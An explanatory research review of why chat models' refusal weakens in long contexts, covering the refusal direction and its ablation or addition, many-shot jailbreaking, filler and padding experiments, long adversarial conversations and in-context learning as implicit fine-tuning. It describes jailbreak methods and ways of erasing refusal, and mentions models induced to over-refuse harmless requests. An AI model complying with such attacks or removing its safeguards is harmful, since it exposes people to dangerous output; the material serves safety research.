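# Why refusal weakens as context grows: what happens inside language models

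## What happens inside a model when it refuses a request?

A chat model refuses a request when it declines to carry it out. Chat models are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions, and also to turn down requests whose answers could do harm. This training mostly works on short, plainly worded requests. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) reports that five of the six open models it tested responded safely to plain harmful requests 99 or 100 per cent of the time.

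Models refuse less reliably when a request arrives in a long context. The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next token (roughly, its next word), including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own written reasoning. A model that refuses a request presented by itself will sometimes comply with the same request after a long run of examples, filler text or conversation.

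Counting refusals can show that refusal weakens as context grows, but not why, because models can produce the same behavior through different computations. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three sibling models that all named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. One model used exactly two internal components for the task, and the other two used exactly three. Two failures of refusal that look the same may likewise have different causes, so explaining them requires evidence from inside the model.

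### Tokens, layers and attention

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next one.

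Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it without overwriting anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the state at any layer as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the components that have written to it so far. Because the state is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component contributed, remove a contribution or add an extra one, and then let the rest of the model run as usual.

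A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), which traces how data flows through applications built on language models, treats attention as the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information this way, though some hybrid designs have other layers that also do so. In a standard transformer, then, a harmful word in the middle of a request can affect the first word of the answer only if attention carries something about it forward.

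The units that do the carrying are attention heads, of which each layer has many working in parallel. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors derived from the residual stream. To update position *t*, the head multiplies the query at *t* with the key at each position up to and including *t*, which gives one score per position (after division by a constant that keeps the scores in range). Later positions do not count, since the model has not reached them yet. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

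weight on token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens up to *t*

A head's attention weights always sum to one, because each is a share of the same total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When text is added, any weight it receives is therefore taken from the text that was already there. The attention share of a stretch of text is the fraction of a head's weight that falls on it.

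Finally, the head uses the weights to average the values of all the positions and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. Attention share is therefore an imperfect measure of influence, because a token's contribution also depends on the size of its value. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value is close to zero.

### Where the request sits

The model receives a chat as one unbroken sequence of tokens, which a template assembles with special markers between the parts. System instructions, also called the system prompt, come first and contain the rules a developer sets for the model. Some chat models ship with a default system prompt, while others don't. The user's and model's turns follow in order. The current request is in the latest user turn, and after it the template adds a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's.

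Those closing tokens are important to researchers because the model produces the first word of its answer from the residual stream at the last of them. By that point, attention has been able to gather information from the whole context and the model has not yet begun its answer, so a measurement taken there captures the state from which the answer begins. In a long conversation, that position is far from the system instructions, and all the turns in between compete with them for attention.

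### The refusal direction

The most widely used measure of refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The team first looked for the specific attention heads and neurons that produce refusal. According to an earlier preview of the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they found a rough outline of such a circuit but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests all lead to one common feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once that feature is present.

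A feature in this sense is a direction. An internal state with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving the point one way or another can change how strongly the state expresses some concept. To find the direction for refusal, the team ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer (in some models, at another of the tokens that follow the instruction). They then subtracted one average from the other:

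**d** = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

**r** = **d** ÷ ‖**d**‖

The second line divides the difference by its length, so **r** has length one and records only a direction. This gives one candidate for each layer. The team kept the candidate whose removal worked best at stopping refusals on a separate set of harmful instructions.

With **r** in hand, the size of any state **x** along it is a single number, the refusal component:

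*c* = **x** · **r**

Ablation removes that component and leaves everything else in the state alone:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **r**) **r**

Addition pushes the state along the direction by a chosen amount α:

**x**′ = **x** + α**r**

Adding a direction to change behaviour in this way goes by the name of steering.

Suppose a model's states have only two dimensions, and the average state is (4, 2) on harmful requests and (1, −2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The state (4, 2) has a refusal component of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. Ablation subtracts 4.0 times the direction, which is (2.4, 3.2), and leaves (1.6, −1.2). The refusal component is now 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. A harmless request with the state (3, −1) has a component of 1.0. Adding 3.0 times the direction raises the component to the harmful average of 4.0 and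 changes the state to (4.8, 1.4).

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token position, so that no later part of the model could write it back in. They added the direction at only one layer, the one they had taken it from. In the preview, they set the amount added so that the refusal component on a harmless prompt matched its average on harmful prompts.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as the hypothesis predicted. The preview describes tests of the first effect on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from fraud to malware, and of the second on 128 ordinary instructions. Refusals were identified by stock phrases of apology, and a separate classifier judged whether the answers were unsafe, to help avoid counting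 a harmless evasion as compliance. The induced refusals could be absurd. For example, Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

More recently, He and colleagues repeated the test in five models and also found that changing one dimension out of thousands had very large effects. Removing a direction cut refusals on 572 harmful requests from 65–91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Adding a direction made the same models refuse 94.5–99.8 per cent of harmless requests.

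Arditi and colleagues left open what produces the refusal component, and later studies have partly answered this. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a small subset of the attention and MLP components in the earlier layers produces it. Chu and colleagues describe a chain in which attention heads respond to harmful words, MLP neurons pass on and strengthen the signal, and further heads add it to the residual stream while the model generates its refusal. They compute their refusal direction by averaging the model's states over the tokens of the answer, whereas Arditi and colleagues used states from before the answer starts. Studies that report a "refusal component" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

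The method also does not establish that the "refusal direction" represents refusal, as its name implies. The preview concedes that the direction may stand for "harm" or "danger" instead. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that can be used to control refusal need not be the model's only representation of it, or a complete one. Later studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), dispute whether refusal is a single direction at all. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Steering these models away from refusal had a weaker effect when the researchers held the written reasoning fixed than when they let the model rewrite it under steering. Reasoning written under steering kept some of its influence even after the researchers switched the steering off. In these models refusal depends on the text of the reasoning as well as on the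 internal state, and that text is part of the context.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The studies of long contexts draw on several kinds of measurement, and they do not all license the same conclusions.

The easiest evidence to collect is a measurement taken while the model runs, which can be the refusal component, an attention share, or the output of a probe (a small classifier trained to predict some property from internal states). All of these show correlation. If the refusal component is low whenever a model complies, the low value may cause the compliance, or something earlier may cause both. Long contexts make the cause harder to identify, because a prompt with a hundred examples before the request differs from the bare request in length, topic and format all at once. A probe can also accurately predict a property that doesn't affect the outcome. In an experiment by Zou and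 colleagues on the model Vicuna 13B, mentioned in the preview, a direction for harmfulness still sorted harmful from harmless requests correctly after the researchers had appended text that made the model comply.

Ablation goes further than correlation by removing a component and observing what breaks. Chu and colleagues began with correlation, comparing pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, and picking out the heads whose attention shifted most towards the harmful word. They then set the outputs of those heads to zero, up to 5 per cent of all heads, and measured how much the later refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. This contribution fell steeply, but it barely changed when they silenced the same number of heads at random. The random control matters because removing enough of any network will damage most of what it does.

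The third experiment inserted the output of the harm-detecting heads from the run on the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one, holding everything else fixed, and then did the reverse. In five of the six models, the first swap closed between 19.5 and 34.6 per cent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap closed between 39.4 and 70.6 per cent. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7 and 18.2 per cent. The chain from harm-detecting heads to refusal heads therefore exists in most of these models but carries only part of the signal, and in Llama 3 most of the signal seems to travel some other way. This experiment also measured an internal quantity, not how often the models refused.

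Ablation, or removing a component, shows that refusal depends on that component, but not that the component failed in any particular case. A fault elsewhere in the model could also have prevented the refusal. If removing a component changes nothing, that component may still contribute to refusal, because other components may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this tendency the hydra effect.

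Restoration most directly tests why a long context weakens refusal. The researcher takes a case in which the model complied, finds a signal that is weaker than it was for the request alone, restores it to that earlier strength and checks whether the model now refuses. If it does, the loss of that signal probably explains the failure. If the model still complies, the cause is elsewhere or later in the model's computation.

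This test is easy to get wrong, because adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a request for book recommendations. A strong push will therefore almost certainly restore refusal in a long context, whatever caused it to weaken. The same caution applies to strengthening components across the board. When Chu and colleagues scaled up the safety neurons in Qwen2.5 by half, the share of safe responses under an attack that appends machine-optimised text to the request rose from 27 to 88 per cent. But the permanent edit they built from their best combination of such changes also raised that model's refusals of borderline, harmless prompts from 18.8 to 28.0 per cent, so some of the gain may be a general readiness to refuse. A convincing test restores only the amount of the direction that was lost, shows that the model still answers harmless requests in the same context, and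 compares the effect with that of a random direction of equal size.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) comes near this standard, though it ran the test in reverse, on text that raised the refusal rate of eight models when inserted at the end of a request. Subtracting one and a half times each model's average shift along its own refusal direction removed between 41 and 92 per cent of the increase. Subtracting half as much always removed less, and shifts of equal size in random directions changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points. In the Llama model, more than half of the increase remained even though the correction was larger than the average shift, so the direction accounts for a substantial part of the effect in that model but not all of it.

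### Four candidate mechanisms

Several things can go wrong inside a model at once. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined one model in which adversarial text placed after the request had defeated refusal. It found that the refusal component was suppressed and that attention had moved off the request. Either change might have caused the other. Researchers' explanations for why refusal weakens in long contexts overlap in a similar way.

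A longer context may shrink the internal signal of refusal, so that the answer starts from a state closer to the one a harmless request would produce. The model may also pay less attention to the system instructions as text accumulates, so the developer's rules influence its answer less. It may instead pay less attention to the harmful request itself, so that too little information about the request reaches the positions where refusal would form. Or the context may shift the model from its trained assistant character to a different one that would naturally comply.

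## Which long inputs weaken refusal, and is length or content responsible?

The best-known way to weaken refusal with a long context is to fill it with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The real request comes after these demonstrations. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that five demonstrations had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 made it comply consistently. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

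More demonstrations also make the prompt longer, so either the number of demonstrations or the length could explain the rise. One variation suggests that content matters. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, even though those prompts were also long. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception.

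### Harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from content by changing what filled the context. They tested chat models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o had all refused when given only an ordinary instruction and no examples.

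Each prompt began with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with the request. The filler took several forms:

- harmful question-and-answer pairs from public datasets
- ordinary question-and-answer pairs, or an equal mix of ordinary and harmful ones
- a single pair, harmful or ordinary, over and over again
- essays by Paul Graham
- lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder, either as prose or in the form of questions and answers

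The team ran each condition five times with the examples in different orders and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as harmful or not. They reported the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

On the Llama models, harmless filler often weakened refusal more than harmful examples did, which we would not expect if models complied only by imitating harmful examples. Ordinary question-and-answer pairs produced a higher attack success rate than harmful pairs at every length. Lorem ipsum matched or beat the harmful pairs, as did a single ordinary pair that filled the whole context. The Qwen models were generally more resistant to harmless filler, although the essays were especially effective on the largest of them.

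Kim and colleagues found that attack success depended mainly on how many tokens the examples filled, and less on the number of examples. They compared 128 long harmful pairs, 512 medium ones and 2,048 short ones, with each set filling the same 128,000 tokens. The topic of the pairs made no consistent difference, which conflicts with the earlier result on deception and discrimination. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the conflict. Their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones, and unfamiliar examples may have a stronger effect.

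Attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, then rose again as the input neared the 128,000-token limit. With essays as filler, the peak came later, between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B became vulnerable only at the limit.

The curves in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* look smoother partly because many of them measure something else. For much of their analysis, Anil and colleagues took particular harmful answers and calculated the probability that the model would produce them. After *n* demonstrations, the result followed a power law:

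average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more probable. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as demonstrations are added, and K is the lower limit it approaches. Kim and colleagues object that this quantity can fall a long way without any change in behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily as demonstrations accumulated, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. It also tends to fall as contexts grow in general. Measurements inside a model may likewise change a lot before the model stops refusing.

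### The effect of a permissive instruction

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in whether these attacks succeed, but the instruction at the start of the prompt also had a large effect. Their first experiment compared three instructions: one that described an ordinary helpful chatbot, one that told the model to play an unrestricted AI whose safety rules no longer applied, and a known jailbreak prompt. With the ordinary instruction, the models resisted, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum length. All three phases appeared clearly only with the permissive instructions. The team used the role-playing instruction in the rest of its experiments because the phases were clearest with it.

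The results on harmless filler come from prompts that also told the model to ignore its safety rules. They show that length changes how well such an instruction works, but not that length alone overcomes refusal. The main experiments did not include the natural control, harmless filler after an ordinary instruction. The comparison of instructions used only harmful demonstrations.

Length alone also has difficulty explaining the middle phase, where adding text made the attacks less successful. Perhaps the filler separates the permissive instruction from the request and makes the model less likely to follow it, just as it might with a developer's rules. Kim and colleagues did not test this. They link the decline in attack success to the general loss of ability that models show on long inputs.

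Even so, refusal failed in contexts that contained no harmful examples, so imitation of harmful answers cannot be the whole explanation.

### Padding can also raise refusal rates

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a web search. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers areas such as fraud and disinformation and simulates the tools to prevent real harm. They kept the tasks the same and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

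Adding random tokens after the task description raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent as the padding grew, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5's rate stayed high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding tested on it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the input approached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, where it rose sharply.

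These figures reflect more than changes in caution, because some of the agents were also losing the ability to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Although Grok refused less often, it did not carry out more harmful tasks, since its score on those also fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. They accessed the models through outside services, whose filters may also have affected the results.

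Scores on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after, between the task and the agent's first action. With longer padding, a larger share of refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast, came only after the agent had called at least one tool.

### Length and the share of harmful text

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) test length more cleanly in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked models to translate hateful passages and counted how often the response was harmful. Translation is a harmless task, so a refusal has to be based on the passage instead of the request. To lengthen the input without changing its meaning, they repeated each passage of about 100 tokens until the input filled up to half of the model's context window.

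This test covered six older models. In Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of harmful responses fell slightly as the input grew. Some of these models seemed confused and asked the user to stop repeating the text. More frequent refusals did not cause the drop. The rate rose only in Llama 2 and Llama 3, by up to 7.8 and 21.1 percentage points respectively, and only near the longest inputs.

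Those inputs were short by current standards. Llama 2 has a context window of 4,096 tokens, so its longest input was about 2,000 tokens. How close an input comes to the model's limit may matter more than the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues also saw attack success rise near the limit. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals changed there too, but in the opposite direction.

The proportion of hateful text had a larger effect than the input's length. Chu, Qu and colleagues built inputs from ten passages, about 1,000 tokens in all, and varied how many were hateful. Reducing the hateful passages from ten to one raised the rate of harmful responses by 29 to 49 percentage points in Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything regardless of the proportion, and Vicuna's output became unstable. The position of the hateful text also had an effect. When one hateful passage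 was in the middle of five, Llama 3 gave a harmful response 80 per cent of the time.

Harmless text can weaken refusal in an input of only a page or two. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, harmless filler made the prompt longer and also made the harmful request a smaller share of it. Some of the apparent effect of length may come from that smaller share. Researchers have drawn the same distinction for safety classifiers. An effect of share would fit the otherwise odd finding that ordinary pairs weakened refusal more than harmful ones on the Llama models.

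GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful translations 30 percentage points less often when it received five different hateful passages than when it received five copies of one. But demonstrations weakened refusal more when they were varied. The effects probably differ because demonstrations include an assistant's compliant answers, which give the model a pattern to continue. Hateful passages contain no such pattern, and several different ones may make the harm easier to detect.

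### Newer models and explicit requests

Newer models are much harder to mislead with surrounding text when the harmful request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They inserted each of 100 harmful requests word for word into a long text and ended the prompt with a neutral question asking the model to combine the information.

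On average, the models were safe in 100 per cent of cases with no added text, 96 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 95 per cent at 64,000. At the longest length, 14 of the 15 models scored at least 91 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 55 per cent. The standard was somewhat lenient because an attack counted as successful only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest mark for fulfilling the harmful goal.

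Fu and colleagues then split the same requests into fragments, none of which stated the harmful goal, so the model had to infer it. In the hardest version, the model received four fragments and also had to infer an unstated link between them. The table compares that version with the explicit requests.

| Model | Explicit request: safe at 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens | Inferred request: safe at 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens |
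|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100 / 96 / 95% | 52 / 40 / 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 92 / 67 / 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 84 / 54 / 42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 / 100 / 99% | 86 / 59 / 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 / 100 / 100% | 29 / 61 / 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 72 / 55% | 18 / 11 / 14% |

Having to infer the request lowered the average by 48 points before the team added any text. Adding text lowered it by another 12 points by 16,000 tokens, with no further drop by 64,000. Individual models varied widely, and Qwen3-Next-80B became safer with more text. The models did not seem to fail because they lost track of the fragments, since they accurately reconstructed harmless requests split in the same way, and the position of the fragments made little difference.

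So the results on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 do not hold for most newer models when requests are explicit, at least up to 64,000 tokens. The rise that Kim and colleagues saw near 128,000 tokens is outside this range, and Fu and colleagues did not combine their long texts with a permissive instruction.

### Long conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. They used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

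The three models were GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. Depending on the model and the request, between 85 and 100 per cent of first replies were safe. In a set of short conversations, the share of safe replies fell to between 38 and 61 per cent by the sixth reply. In longer conversations, it was between 15 and 44 per cent by the 51st reply.

Both of these 2026 studies tested GPT-OSS-20B. It was safe in 99 per cent of cases when an explicit request was placed inside 64,000 tokens of text, but by the end of the long conversations only 28 per cent of its replies to one request and 38 per cent to the other were safe. The studies used different requests and graders, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that for this model the content of a long context matters more than its length.

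It is less clear which part of the content is responsible, because as a conversation goes on, the text gets longer, the user applies more pressure, and the model may have made more concessions. Salmani and Lewis found some evidence that earlier turns matter. The classifier labeled more of the user's messages safe as the conversations continued, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. They infer that earlier concessions make later ones more likely, but warn that a message that looks safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. A useful comparison would be an equally long, harmless conversation that ends with the harmful request.

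Non-adversarial users run into the problem too. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI published no measurements with this statement.

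### Training on short inputs

One explanation for these failures is that developers train models to be safe mostly on short inputs. Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training uses single harmful prompts and gives feedback on isolated responses. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suggest that their agents may have lost ability because long tasks were unlike anything in the models' training. If so, a model may have learned to refuse in short contexts but not in long ones.

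Kim and colleagues provide some indirect support by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow instructions. Before tuning, harmful demonstrations led to more harmful answers than ordinary demonstrations did. After tuning, the model resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to ordinary ones. Llama 3.1's developer had reported training it against many-shot jailbreaking, so the tuned model did better on a kind of long input that its training had covered and worse on one that it probably had not.

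However, this comparison covers only one model, and it is better evidence about the kind of text used in training than about the text's length. The untuned model is also an imperfect baseline because it wasn't trained to answer requests, so it may have failed to produce harmful answers for reasons unrelated to refusal.

More safety training alone may not solve the problem. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the outset but did not reduce α, the rate at which further demonstrations weakened that protection. If α is 0.5, K is zero and training doubles C, four times as many demonstrations would return the model to where it was before the training. Training on the attack itself likewise "merely delayed" the failure, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Anthropic had more success with classifying and modifying the prompt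 before the model received it, which in one case cut the attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

OpenAI's later results are more encouraging. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. In the 2026 tests, earlier messages revealed the danger in a later request, so a model that used the context well would have become more cautious. Both evaluations are OpenAI's own, and neither isolates the effect of training on longer texts.

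*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. It reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but it gives no figures. If better memory for instructions was enough to help, at least some failures in long contexts may begin when the model forgets its instructions, before any question of refusal arises.

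## How do harmful demonstrations move a model's internal state away from refusal?

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed request and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the request. As the number of demonstrations increased, the state moved progressively from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

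The researchers argue that the demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful answers, and they used this theory to design a defence that works very well. But the defence's success is weaker evidence for the theory than they suggest, and the theory also has gaps.

### The drift of a fixed request

To plot the states, Chen and colleagues reduced each one from thousands of numbers to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests, each presented alone, so that the two axes mainly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They then kept the axes fixed and plotted the state at the last token of each longer prompt.

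After one demonstration, the states lay in the harmful region. After 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 fell between the two in order. Fixing the axes in advance was sensible, because axes derived from the long prompts would have captured whatever changed most as demonstrations accumulated, whether or not it was related to harm.

Chen and colleagues conclude that every demonstration adds a small, consistent push in the same direction. The plot does not establish this, because points can lie along a line at any spacing. The number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so if each demonstration added an equal push, the clusters for 8 and 16 demonstrations would be eight times as far apart as the clusters for 1 and 2. The paper describes the order of the clusters but not the distances between them.

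The drift also matches the models' behaviour only loosely. With 32 demonstrations, twice as many as in the plot, Qwen answered 39.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one standard test set and 43.5 per cent in another. The first figure may be too high, because in a later experiment in the paper the rate rose from 22.0 per cent at 32 demonstrations to 39.5 per cent at 256. If the plotted request is typical, Qwen's state had crossed to the harmless side while the model was still refusing most harmful requests. In the later experiment, which used up to 256 demonstrations, Llama's attack success rate peaked at 63.5 per cent with 64. If the push had kept accumulating, the rate should have kept rising.

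A more basic problem is that the experiment had no control with harmless demonstrations of equal length. Each added demonstration brought another harmful answer, but it also made the prompt longer and strengthened its question-and-answer format. The axes came from short prompts with no examples, so harmless exchanges might move the state the same way. This possibility is serious because Kim and colleagues found that harmless filler can also weaken refusal.

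Even with that control, a map with two axes could not show which property of the state had changed. *HARC* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reports that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in some layers, and that in Llama they diverge most in the late layers. On a map that separates harmful from harmless requests, a weaker harmfulness signal and a weaker refusal signal could look the same. The state may also have moved far in dimensions the map leaves out.

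### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case. Fine-tuning also teaches a model from examples, but it changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, which in-context learning leaves unchanged. Since both can produce similar behaviour from the same examples, researchers have asked whether in-context learning is a kind of fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt.

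Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. For each example, the software computes a loss, which is higher the less probable the model makes the desired answer. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise it fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − (η ÷ N) × (sum of the gradients for N examples)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

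The idea that a transformer might do something like this while processing a prompt began with very simple models. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer without softmax can, with the right weights, exactly reproduce one step of gradient descent on linear regression (fitting a linear rule to pairs of numbers). Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers can also imitate other learning algorithms. Dai and colleagues then extended the claim to large GPT models working on ordinary language tasks.

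*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and removes most of its restrictions. It proves that the effect of any context on a transformer layer is equivalent to a change in the weights of the layer's MLP. Chen and colleagues build the first half of their theory on this result.

### The change in the weights

The MLP in each layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. At the last token, this input is **a** when the request stands alone and **b** when demonstrations precede it. The two differ because attention has mixed information from the demonstrations into **b**.

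With the demonstrations present, the MLP computes W**b**. It would compute the same thing without them if W changed by an amount ΔW such that (W + ΔW)**a** = W**b**. Many changes satisfy this equation. The smallest is

ΔW = W(**b** − **a**) **a**ᵀ ÷ ‖**a**‖²

where **a**ᵀ is **a** written as a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a grid in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians say that such a grid has rank one.

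For example, suppose **a** = (1, 2), **b** = (3, 3), and W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The request alone gives W**a** = (3, 4), and the request with the demonstrations gives W**b** = (6, 6). The difference is (3, 2), and the squared length of **a** is 5. The first row of ΔW is therefore 3 × (1, 2) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 1.2), and the second is 2 × (1, 2) ÷ 5 = (0.4, 0.8). Adding these to W gives the rows (1.6, 2.2) and (0.4, 2.8). The new matrix multiplied by **a** gives (1.6 + 4.4, 0.4 + 5.6) = (6, 6), so the request alone now produces the same output that W produced with the demonstrations.

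The model never carries out this calculation, and its weights stay the same. The result shows only that two different computations have the same output. In a full transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and goes straight into the residual stream, so an exact match requires a second correction, a vector added to the layer's output. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to the ones researchers add to steer a model. They checked the full equivalence in a ten-layer transformer, and the layer outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

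Chen and colleagues use a version that removes the context one token at a time. It drops the first token of the first demonstration and compensates with a rank-one change to W, then repeats this for each following token until only the request is left. A prompt with 16 demonstrations becomes a long series of small changes to the weights, which resembles training on one item after another.

But the equivalence is too general to explain why refusal weakens. It holds for any text, including lorem ipsum, and for any weights, including those of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any series of changes can be written that way with a suitable choice of loss. For refusal, the important question is whether the changes point in the same direction as those that real fine-tuning on harmful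 answers would make.

ΔW also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which produces one new set of weights that applies to every input. ΔW depends on **a**, so it has to be recalculated for each token. In the example, it has no effect on an input at right angles to **a**, such as (2, −1).

The best evidence for a real resemblance comes from a transformer trained on linear regression. Dherin and colleagues gave it examples in a prompt, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, and found that the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions and reduced errors in similar ways. The experiment did not involve language or refusal. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which extends the theorem, leaves studying these changes in language-trained models to future work.

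### From weights to activations

The second half of the theory concerns the request's internal state, or activations. If fine-tuning moved the parameters by one small step, the state **z** that the request produces would shift by approximately

Δ**z** ≈ −(η ÷ N) × (sum over the N demonstrations of J**g**)

In this formula, **g** is the gradient for one demonstration, and J measures how much **z** changes when each parameter changes. A demonstration moves the request's state only if the parameters whose change would make the demonstration's harmful answer more probable also affect how the model processes the request.

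The formula comes from *COLD-Steer* by Sharma and Trivedi (2026). They used it to estimate how a real gradient step on a few examples would change a model's states, then added that change to the states. This steered the model towards a chosen behaviour with far fewer examples than the best earlier method needed. Shifts derived from gradients can therefore change behaviour, but Sharma and Trivedi did not use the formula to measure what happens when a model has the examples in its prompt.

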